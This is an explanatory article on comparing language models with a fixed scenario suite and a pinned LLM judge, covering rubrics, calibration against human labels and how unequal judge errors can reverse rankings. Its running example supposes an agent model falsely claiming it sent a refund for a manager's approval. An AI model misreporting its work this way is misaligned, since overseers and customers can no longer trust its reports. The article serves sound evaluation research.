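# Comparing language models with a frozen scenario suite and a fixed LLM judge

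## What is a frozen suite with a fixed judge, and how is a comparison run?

A frozen suite with a fixed judge is a way to compare language models by running each one on the same fixed set of test cases and having one fixed language model grade all the responses. The method suits models from different providers and tasks with free-text answers, where there are too many possible good responses to list in an answer key.

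A *scenario* is a test case consisting of a prompt or situation that the evaluator puts to a model and a statement of what counts as a pass. A *frozen suite* is a set of scenarios that stays the same for every model in the comparison. The *target model*, or *target*, is the model being tested, and the *judge* is the language model that grades its responses. The judge grades each response using a *rubric*, the written grading criteria, and its decision is a *verdict*, here usually pass or fail. The *pass rate* is the share of scenarios that receive a pass verdict. A *fixed judge* has the same model version, prompt, rubric and settings for every target. Changing any of these makes it a different judge, even if the model's name stays the same.

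As an example, someone has to choose between two invented models, A and B, from different providers, for an assistant that talks to the public and sometimes acts on a customer's behalf. They have written 200 scenarios, 50 in each of four categories. In the first category, users make harmful requests, which the model should decline. In the second, users make harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how to kill a stuck process on a computer, and the model should simply help. The third category puts the model under pressure to endorse a false claim. The fourth consists of agent tasks, in which the model uses tools such as a mailbox or a customer database and must follow a rule, such as getting a manager's approval for refunds above a certain sum.

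### The steps of a run

Before running any target, the evaluator writes the scenarios and, for each one, a pass criterion that leaves little to the judge's interpretation. "The response is responsible" is a poor criterion, because the judge has to decide what "responsible" means and may decide differently on the next response. "The response contains no working instructions, whatever else it contains" is much better. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, supports ordered levels and unordered labels as well as yes-or-no criteria. But a pass rate requires a yes or no for each response, so a suite that uses levels also needs a cut-off, which the evaluator should write down before seeing any results.

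First drafts of a rubric tend to have holes that only real responses expose. The best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), therefore allows evaluators to refine rubrics on early outputs, but wants the tuning done on items that play no part in the final results. (The Network brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its document mostly concerns tests of capability and leaves refusal tests out of scope, but the advice on graders and records carries over.)

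The evaluator then freezes the suite by storing it under a version number, often with a hash (a short fingerprint, computed from a file, that changes if the file does). *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed built at the software company EPAM Systems that freezes the whole plan of a run. Code checks the plan, sorts the list of runs, hashes it and freezes it before execution, so that the same runs in a different order get the same hash and a later rerun can replay exactly what happened before. The International Network recommends version labels in which a design change, an adjustment and a bug fix each raise a different digit. Even a bug fix matters when comparing models. If it changes a pass criterion, the old and new verdicts on that scenario can't be compared, and the evaluator has to grade every target on it again.

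Next the evaluator gives all 200 scenarios to each target and stores the responses, starting with a small trial batch to catch bugs. The record should include the full inputs and outputs, the model version, the provider, the settings and the code version. Storing responses before grading them lets people or another judge grade them again later without rerunning the targets.

Agent tasks need a fuller record than chats do. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary judge has only the text it is given, so it can't inspect files, database entries or live web pages. Suppose model B writes that it sent a refund to a manager for approval. The judge can check this claim only if the stored record includes B's tool calls and the state of the database afterwards.

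The judge then grades each response. It receives the scenario, the rubric and the response, preferably without the name of the model that wrote it, and returns a verdict and perhaps a reason. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), for example, the judge's prompt covers one rubric item at a time and asks for a yes-or-no judgment with a short justification. The evaluator *pins* the judge by calling one exact version of it, ideally through a dated identifier, because the provider can point a general name at a newer model. If the provider offers no dated identifier, the evaluator can at least record the day of access.

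Small technical settings are also part of the judge. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) ran four judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's word choice, and allowed each only three possible answers. One judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, often wrote out long reasoning before its answer. If the limit on output length is tight, the reasoning can use it all up, and the pipeline then records a formatting error instead of a verdict. The experimenters raised the limit for that judge and retried the empty replies. Counting missing verdicts as fails would lower a target's pass rate for a reason unrelated to the target.

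The evaluator then counts the verdicts and reports each target's total and pass rate, overall and by category. The evaluator also keeps the individual verdicts and the judge's logs with the targets' responses.

### Grading one response, or choosing between two

All of this assumes *single grading*, also called pointwise grading, in which the judge reads one response and gives a verdict on it alone. In *pairwise choice*, the judge reads two responses to the same scenario and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both formats and their drawbacks.

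Pairwise choice is better than single grading at detecting small differences. Two answers may both deserve a pass even though one is plainly clearer, and single grading will often miss that. But pairwise choice requires many more judgments. Ten models make 45 pairs, so comparing every pair on 200 scenarios takes 9,000 judgments, or 18,000 if the judge reads each pair in both orders to guard against a preference for whichever answer comes first. Single grading takes 2,000. Adding an eleventh model to single grading takes another 200 judgments and doesn't change the existing ones.

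One way to avoid the growth in pairs is to compare every model with the same opponent. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a test of this kind, built from 500 difficult prompts that users had typed into a public chatbot site. A GPT-4 judge compared each model's answer with a stored answer from another version of GPT-4, so adding a new model takes only 500 more comparisons.

For scenarios like those in the A and B suite, pairwise choice can hide the fact that both models failed, which is a worse problem than its cost. If both hand over the harmful instructions, the result is still a win for one of them or a tie. A pass criterion catches both failures. However, single grading produces absolute grades, which are likely to shift more than pairwise preferences if somebody changes the judge model. In the 2023 tests, the two formats mostly agreed. When Zheng and colleagues converted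 GPT-4's single grades into preferences, these matched its pairwise choices in 97% of the first-turn cases where neither format gave a tie, and in 70% when ties were included.

Either format can include a reference answer. On ten maths questions, each run in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, because it followed mistakes in the answers it was judging. The count fell to 3 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately beforehand. If a scenario has a known right answer, its rubric should therefore include it.

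### Why both parts stay fixed

In the notation of You and colleagues, a judge is a function, verdict = J(x, C), where x is the response and C is everything else the judge receives, including the rubric. Model A's pass rate is the number of scenarios on which J(x, C) is a pass when x is A's response, divided by 200. Model B's is calculated the same way from B's responses. If J and the 200 values of C are identical in both calculations, only x differs. A gap between the two pass rates should then come from the models themselves, leaving aside chance and the possibility that the judge favours one model's answers.

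If J or C changes, the gap could come from that change instead of from the models. Even rewording the judge's prompt can change J substantially. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.6% accuracy as a judge with the base prompt and 82.3% with a long one. If an evaluator graded A with the base prompt and B with the long one, the change of prompt could easily produce a bigger difference than the one between the models.

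Grynets and colleagues make this a rule that their software enforces. Two measurements are comparable only if they concern the same attribute, use the same dataset version and share the same evaluation context, which includes the evaluator version and scoring protocol. The interface warns users who select measurements from different contexts. The International Network is just as strict about grading and calls for the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. It is less strict about how evaluators elicit responses, since a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, and an evaluator who wants to know the best a model can do may have reason to vary the prompt.

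Fixing the scenarios also lets the evaluator compare the models case by case. On each scenario, both models pass, both fail, only A passes, or only B passes. The difference between the totals comes entirely from the scenarios that only one model passes, so someone who wants to know why A scored higher can read those responses. If each model had a different set of scenarios, the evaluator could compare only their averages.

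### Why use a judge when exact-match checks exist?

An exact-match check compares the response with a stored answer. It takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and works well when the answer is a multiple-choice letter or a number. But a refusal has no stored answer to match. A program that searches for "I can't help with that" would pass a response that opens with those words and then supplies the requested instructions, and it would fail a polite refusal worded differently. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much wording a response shares with a reference text, have a similar problem with open-ended questions. People can grade these responses, but RAND describes expert grading as slow and expensive enough to constrain evaluation at scale. A language model can read for meaning and grade thousands of responses quickly.

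There is a case for using an LLM judge only for criteria that code cannot check, as Grynets and colleagues do. *DevBench* (2026), a test of code completion, shows what can happen otherwise. GPT-5.5 had the largest share of completions that passed executable tests, 43.5%, but the LLM judge gave it 6.11, against 9.22 for Mistral Medium 3.5, whose code passed less often. The judge had not malfunctioned, since its rubric covered relevance and helpfulness, but anyone who wanted working code would have picked the wrong model from its ranking. In the A and B suite, a program could check the refund rule against the database log, but a person or a model has to read the replies to tell whether a model gave in to a false claim.

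### From MT-Bench to present uses

The best-known early example is MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues published in June 2023. It has 80 fixed questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities. Each question has two turns. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In single-answer grading, GPT-4 scored each turn out of ten, and a model's result was the average over all 160 turns. In the same month, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) put MT-Bench scores on a public leaderboard, next to a ranking based on votes by users who asked their own questions.

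To test whether GPT-4 could stand in for human graders, the MT-Bench team collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on the answers of six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4's pairwise choices on first-turn answers agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the rates drop to 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, though neither rate was especially high. Agreement also depended on how far apart the models were, rising from about 70% for closely matched pairs, where an evaluator most needs the judge to be right, to nearly 100% for lopsided ones.

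MT-Bench measured helpfulness and largely ignored safety, though its creators expected that changing the judge's prompt would extend the method to safety. Later suites cover many other uses. The EPAM testbed profiles models for customer and enterprise support, for answering questions from documentation and for moving databases between systems. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026) a judge checks financial spreadsheets built by AI agents against 109 criteria. Suites in practical use can be small. Those in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) have between 9 and 100 cases, and some of them grade contract work against assertions written for each case. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, asked in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comments on draft guidance. The method is also used in alignment audits, which look for behaviour such as deception. In these audits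 another language model, the *auditor*, often plays the user, which raises further problems (see "Do all the models sit the same test?").

### The result for A and B

Back to the two invented models. Both have answered all 200 scenarios, and one pinned judge has graded the 400 responses with one rubric. By its verdicts, the passes are:

| Category (50 scenarios each) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
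| Harmful requests to decline | 50 | 35 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 30 | 48 |
| Pressure to endorse a false claim | 45 | 32 |
| Agent tasks with a rule to keep | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 160 (80%) | 150 (75%) |

A is ahead by ten scenarios, or five percentage points. It passed all the harmful requests, while B failed 15 of them. But A failed 20 of the harmless requests, and B failed two.

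## How is the judge's accuracy checked?

The reliability of Model A's ten-scenario lead depends on the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. To check them, the evaluator has people label a sample of the stored responses as pass or fail, using the judge's rubric, and then compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. The labelled sample is called the *calibration set*.

### Labelling a sample

The labellers should not see the judge's verdicts or each other's labels, since knowing that a response has already passed could sway them. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used this design. Its developers drew three items at random for each of 53 diseases or conditions, 159 in all. Three senior physicians who had not helped to write the rubrics then decided whether a model's responses met each criterion, without seeing each other's judgments or the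 automated grader's.

All 159 responses came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A judge can be accurate on one model's responses and less accurate on another's, so the person choosing between A and B needs to check the judge on labelled responses from both.

The responses that people label also need to include enough bad ones. The judge passed all 50 of A's answers to harmful requests. If people label a dozen of these and agree that every one is a pass, the evaluator learns that the judge passes good refusals, but not whether it would fail a bad answer. B's answers in the same category are more useful, because the judge failed 15 of them. People should also label some of the B answers that the judge passed, since any bad ones it missed will be among them.

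### Agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of responses on which the judge and the people give the same answer. It can be high even for a useless judge. Suppose people label 100 responses, passing 90 and failing 10. The table shows three possible judges, each with 90% raw agreement.

| | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses passed (of 90) | 90 | 85 | 81 |
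| Bad responses failed (of 10) | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 94% | 90% |
| Specificity | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Judge X passes everything, so it never catches a bad response. Judge Z catches nine out of ten bad responses. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly passing responses that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of truly failing responses that it fails. In practice, human labels determine which responses count as truly passing or failing.

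*Cohen's kappa* adjusts raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the people each kept their overall pass rate but assigned passes and fails at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect. People pass 90% of the responses and Judge X passes 100%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and kappa is 0. Judge Z passes 82 responses, 81 good and one bad, so its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756, and its kappa is 0.59.

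Kappa also depends on the mix of responses. If only 50 of the 100 responses deserved a pass, and Judge Z still got 90% of each kind right, its kappa would be 0.80, even though the judge would be no better. Kappas from suites with different pass rates therefore aren't directly comparable. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix, and they separate wrong fails from wrong passes. An evaluator needs both measures to correct a pass rate for judge error (see "When do the judge's errors cancel out between models?").

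The balance between wrong passes and wrong fails matters because they offset each other in the pass rate. On 200 responses, ten of each leave the pass rate unchanged, while twenty wrong passes and no wrong fails raise it by ten points. Raw agreement is 90% in both cases. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), thirteen models marked trivia answers against reference answers. The task was so clear-cut that human labellers matched their own majority vote 98.5% of the time. Even so, the best judges' scores could differ from the human scores by up to 5 points, which is as much as A's lead over B.

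Results on public test sets are a poor substitute for a calibration set, because a judge can be accurate on one set and much less accurate on another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared the verdicts of 21 judges with the labels of three public test sets. On RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the labels 89.2% of the time and had a kappa of 0.77. On JudgeBench, which labels answers for objective correctness, its agreement was 66.4% and its kappa 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of about 0.88 on both. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its own verdicts (test-retest reliability of 0.992), but its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29.

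Norman and colleagues equate 85% agreement on MT-Bench with a kappa of about 0.48, taking chance agreement to be one in three, but this claim needs caution. The formula above gives 0.78 for those figures. Ties probably explain the difference, since the agreement rate leaves out comparisons that people called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them. With ties included, the MT-Bench team found 66% agreement, which would give a kappa of 0.49.

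### HealthBench and the limits of human labels

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a large example of a judge tested against experts. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 health conversations and rubrics written by physicians, and that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians in 60 countries. The rubrics have 48,562 different criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether a response meets each criterion.

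To test GPT-4.1 as a judge, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the physicians' labels, which cover 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one response with one criterion, and typically two physicians graded it.

HealthBench measures the grader's accuracy with *macro-F1*. For the answer "met", F1 is twice the number of cases where grader and physician both answer "met", divided by the total number of "met" answers from both. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one. The physicians answered "met" in 77.0% of their decisions. A grader that always answered "met" would have 77% raw agreement, but its macro-F1 over the pooled labels would be only 0.44, the average of 0.87 for "met"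 and 0 for "not met". GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.709.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. How strong a result this is depends on how often physicians agree, and they split on 22.5% of the cases. Such splits limit how high any judge can score, because any verdict matches exactly one of two opposite answers. With two labellers who split this often, even an ideal judge would match both on 77.5% of responses and only one on the rest, for an average agreement of 88.75%. On the split cases, agreement also can't show whether the judge misread the response or took a defensible view of it.

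A judge may agree with physicians as well as another physician does and still not be able to replace a panel of them. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Most disagreement was specific to the case, which tends to average out over many physicians. But a fixed judge that misreads a criterion can make the same mistake on every response.

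The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but didn't change when the medical question itself was uncertain. The effect explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better-written scenarios would reduce disagreement only slightly. Ambiguous scenarios are still worth fixing before freezing the suite.

The physicians' labels cover only 34 of HealthBench's criteria, which makes them weak evidence about GPT-4.1's accuracy on the other 48,000 or so.

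If human agreement is the standard, the evaluator has to decide how close to it the judge must come. In the clinical reasoning benchmark, the developers scored each of the three physicians against the other two, with a fourth settling their disagreements. They would accept the judge if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is rather generous, because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes the condition easier to meet.

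### Which failures judges miss

An overall accuracy figure can hide a criterion on which the judge does badly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' majority vote had an overall kappa of 0.74 against the human consensus, but its kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. The A and B suite has four quite different categories, so its evaluator should check the judge's accuracy in each one.

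Natural samples may contain few failures of any particular kind, so *Time to REFLECT* (2026) added failures deliberately. It used transcripts and reports from research agents, which search for information over many steps and write long answers with sources. A language model inserted one failure into each transcript or report and left the rest unchanged, and two annotators checked the results. Fourteen judges then scored the original and altered versions separately. The paper counted a failure as detected if the judge gave the original a strictly higher score.

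The best detection rates were 45.7% for the 140 reasoning failures, 54.5% for the 132 tool-use failures, and 47.5% for the 200 failures in final reports. Some kinds of failure were much easier to detect than others. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 11 structural errors in tool use, but only 20 of the 54 groundedness failures (roughly, cases where the agent's work isn't based on what its tools returned). Model B's unsupported claim that it had sent a refund for approval would be a groundedness failure.

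These rates count equal scores as misses, so they are not specificities. A judge that gave both versions the same low score would miss the planted failure in this test, even though it might mark both as failing under a pass criterion. Qwen3-32B detected none of the 140 reasoning failures, fewer than random scoring would catch, so it probably gave many pairs equal scores.

### Narrow criteria or an overall grade?

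Judges generally do better with narrow questions. In another REFLECT experiment, four judges scored transcripts and reports both as a whole and as single steps or passages. Detection rates were higher with the smaller pieces in all 16 comparisons, by 2.8 to 34.3 points. For example, GPT-5.4 with a rubric detected 55.7% of reasoning failures in the smaller pieces, up from 37.1% with the whole document. Grading the whole document worked better for a few failures that show up only in context, such as a response that strays from the topic.

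Dividing the grade into several rubric dimensions had less consistent effects. It helped all four judges when they graded final reports but sometimes hurt when they graded transcripts. When Qwen3-32B graded single steps, its detection rate fell from 34.3% with one overall score to 21.4% with a rubric. For a weak judge, the extra work may outweigh the benefit of the guidance.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested judges on the narrowest format, one yes-or-no rubric item at a time. The test used 2,458 items with human labels, including 843 about transcripts of coding agents. These transcripts average 49,400 tokens, the word fragments that models read. The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A judge that guesses gets 50%. GPT-5.4 did best on the coding transcripts, with 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for the human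 labellers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on research reports, with 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for the labellers. The labellers were scored against the final labels, and the best judges were about as accurate as they were.

Those results make the judge look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers had removed ambiguous and unverifiable items, about 6% of the original pool. The final labels can also contain human errors. Two groups labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers rechecked the disagreements, but this would not have caught a mistake that both groups made.

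The judges' two main kinds of mistake were accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement and adding requirements that the rubric didn't contain. In one example, a user asked a coding agent for a secret key. The agent had hidden instructions to keep such keys secret and not to mention the rule. It refused, but described the rule. For one rubric item, the judge had to decide whether the agent had avoided revealing its instructions, and it answered yes because the agent had kept the key secret.

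A judge's strictness also varied with the task. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding transcripts, often treating optional steps as required, but lenient with research reports, where it accepted partial reasoning. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge that is strict on one category will be strict on another.

Putting several rubric items into one call to the judge saves money. This made little difference to accuracy with research reports, but with coding transcripts, four or five items per call lowered every tested judge's score, often by ten points or more.

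The 89.4% here and the detection rates of around 55% in REFLECT come from different tests with different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how much narrow criteria help. REFLECT's comparison of whole documents with smaller pieces is better evidence, because it kept the judges and the planted failures the same. For A and B, it makes sense to give the judge one specific pass criterion per call, especially for agent tasks. Even then, a judge that is right about 90% of the time would misjudge roughly five of each model's 50 agent tasks. Both models passed 35 of these tasks, and that many errors could easily hide a real difference between them.

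### Checking one judge against another

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators sometimes compare several judges with each other instead. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *MCP-Atlas*. They gave 20 models 1,000 tasks that require external tools, for example to search a database and combine the result with information from a website. Experts wrote a list of factual claims that a correct final answer to each task should contain. The judge graded each claim in a separate call, giving 1 if the answer fulfilled it, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 otherwise. A model passed a task if its average score was at least 0.75.

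Three judges graded all 1,000 tasks for every model. The mean pass rate was 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. Each model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points across the judges. Meta's Muse Spark ranked first with all three. Claude Opus 4.7 changed rank the most, placing second with Gemini, third with GPT-5.4 and fifth with Claude Opus 4.6. The rank changes were mostly near the top, where several models had similar scores, but the models in places 15 to 17 also changed order. Bandi and colleagues treat small rank changes near the top as uncertainty in the grading, not as differences in ability.

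If two judges put a model's pass rate 4.6 points apart, at least one of them is wrong by 2.3 points or more. But a small gap doesn't rule out a large error, because all three judges could be ten points too lenient and still agree closely. Bandi and colleagues report no comparison of the verdicts with human labels, so their results show how much the choice of judge matters but not which judge is most accurate.

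Judges can agree and still be wrong when they are all missing the same information. If model B falsely reports that it sent a refund for approval, three judges that see only its final message may all pass the response. Judges can also make the same errors because they have similar weaknesses (see "Do judges favour some models' answers?").

Agreement between judges is better evidence when they are known to make different mistakes. In the rubric-item tests, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped little, on average 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding transcripts. If all three agree on an item of that kind, they are more likely to be right than one judge alone. But the researchers needed human labels for every item to measure the overlap.

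## When do the judge's errors cancel out between models?

A judge that makes mistakes can still rank two models correctly if the mistakes affect both models in the same way. Whether they do depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the evaluator estimates from the calibration set.

Let θ be a model's true pass rate, the share of its responses that deserve a pass. The judge's passes include good responses that it passes correctly and bad responses that it passes by mistake, so

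observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 on both A and B. If 160 of A's 200 responses are good, the judge passes 152 of them and wrongly fails 8. It also wrongly passes 8 of the 40 bad ones, for a total of 160 passes, so A's observed pass rate of 80% is correct. B's observed pass rate is 75%, so its true pass rate θ satisfies 0.75 = 0.95θ + 0.20(1 − θ), which gives θ = 0.733. A is therefore ahead by 6.7 points rather than the observed 5.

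A's measured pass rate is correct only by coincidence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an imperfect judge overrates models with low true pass rates and underrates models with high ones. The judge's errors cancel when the true pass rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For this judge that is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%, which happens to be A's true pass rate.

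### Equal error rates shrink the gap

Rearranging the formula gives

observed pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × θ

where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity, *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the term (1 − specificity) disappears when one pass rate is subtracted from the other, and the observed gap is J times the true gap. Here J is 0.75, and 0.75 × 6.7 = 5.

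If the judge has the same error rates for every model, its errors cancel only partly. The models stay in the right order as long as J is above zero, but they look more alike than they are. Even a good judge shrinks the gaps between them. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy of 89.4% on coding transcripts corresponds to a J of 0.79, which would shrink a ten-point gap to about eight. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J as the measure for choosing a judge.

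### Unequal error rates can reverse the order

Suppose the judge's sensitivity is still 0.95 on A but only 0.85 on B, perhaps because B writes good answers in a style that the judge marks down. J on B is then 0.65, and B's true pass rate is (0.75 − 0.20) / 0.65, or about 85%. B is almost five points ahead of A, even though the judge scored it five points lower.

A smaller difference would also change the result. B overtakes A once the judge's sensitivity on B falls below about 0.89, six points lower than on A. Specificity on B matters much less, because most of B's responses are good. Even if the judge caught every bad response from B, and its sensitivity were back at 0.95, B's true pass rate would be only 79%.

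Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separates the two effects. Taking A as the reference, the observed gap is J on A times the true gap, plus a term for the difference in error rates:

(sensitivity on B − sensitivity on A) × θ_B + (specificity on A − specificity on B) × (1 − θ_B)

In the example, B's true lead of 4.6 points shrinks to 3.5. The difference in sensitivity then subtracts 8.5 points, leaving B five points behind. The order reverses whenever the added term has the opposite sign to the shrunken gap and is larger in size. When two models are closely matched, the shrunken gap is small, so even a modest difference in the judge's error rates can decide which one appears better.

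The order can also reverse when the judge treats both models identically. Suppose it makes no mistakes in three of the four categories but is too lenient on harmless requests that look harmful. In that category, it passes 96% of good responses and 36% of bad ones, whichever model wrote them. It passed 30 of A's responses there and 48 of B's, as expected if A had 20 good responses and B had 50. A's true total is then 150 and B's is 152. The leniency helped only A, because B had no bad responses in that category.

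Li proves the general result that a judge with the same error rates for both models on every scenario can still distort a comparison if it is more accurate on the scenarios where one model does better than on those where the other does. Since A and B fail in different categories, their evaluator should estimate and correct for the judge's error rates separately for each category.

### How much do error rates differ in practice?

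*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The judge saw each question and the model's reasoning, but not the letter of its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key showed which model actually answered more questions correctly.

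The gaps in the table are Gemma 3's pass rate minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points. The last column applies a correction that uses labels from Qwen 2.5 only.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Gap by verdicts | Gap after shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
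| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points ahead of Qwen 2.5, but both judges scored it more than 11 points lower. Most of the error came from unequal sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Mistral Large's specificity was poor on both models, at 0.40 and 0.35.

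The law results show that a poor judge can still get the gap between two models right. Mistral Large measured a gap of 2.5 points, which is almost exactly right, but it passed both models around 70% of the time when the true rates were 33% and 31%. With a J this low, the gap would have shrunk to less than half a point if the judge's error rates had been the same for both models, but they happened to differ in a way that made up the difference. Gemma 4 31B was a much better judge of law, yet it ranked the two models in the wrong order.

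In the maths results, the two models were nearly tied, and the difference in J between them was small enough to be chance with either judge. Yet both judges' scores put Qwen 2.5 ahead, with 95% confidence intervals above zero. When models are this close, a comparison can still mislead even if the difference in J isn't statistically significant.

These judges had no answer key, and most of their J values are far below those of the best judges on narrow rubric items. A better judge would leave less room for such errors, but unequal errors also appear in Li's larger study of coding agents. Li took 20 pairs of agent versions, typically an older configuration and its successor, and had three judges grade their fixes for 250 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Each project's own tests showed whether a fix worked. Li detected a distortion from unequal errors in 32 of the 60 judge-pair combinations.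 In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated a clear improvement that the test results could not establish.

The judges in Li's study also wrongly accepted more failed fixes from stronger agents than from weaker ones, so they would tend to favour whichever agent was already better. In a separate test with customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the reference score ignored. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the habit matters to the customer, which the rubric should specify.

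### When the errors depend on the transcript

Hiding the models' names from the judge doesn't guarantee equal error rates across models. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies a judge that cannot identify the agent it is grading but is less accurate on some transcripts than on others. Suppose the judge passes 95% of good short transcripts and 75% of good long ones. If all of A's good transcripts are short and half of B's are long, the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 on A and 0.85 on B, the same figures that put B ahead earlier.

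Some evidence suggests that the length effect can be much larger. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent transcripts with expert labels. Three judges passed 84% to 88% of the successful transcripts in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% of those in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and long transcripts may differ from short ones in other ways, such as task difficulty.

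They tested the consequences with four partly simulated agents, correcting every agent's pass rate with the same average sensitivity and specificity. They used the exact averages, so no error came from estimating them. The correction still never produced the right ranking in 250 runs, and one agent's pass rate was off by 24.5 points on average. More calls to the same judge wouldn't reliably help, because a majority vote makes the judge wrong more often on the kinds of transcript it usually gets wrong.

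### Errors that differ between prompts

A judge's errors can also be unequal across models even when its overall accuracy is high. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims. Six models answered questions about 180 invented cities, films and scientists under six prompts, some of which pressed the model to accept that the invented thing existed. The scorer used fixed rules and sent ambiguous responses to a language model.

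On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer's F1 was 0.916. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flagged, ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another. These counts are small, and a statistical test across all six prompts did not establish that the true rates differ.

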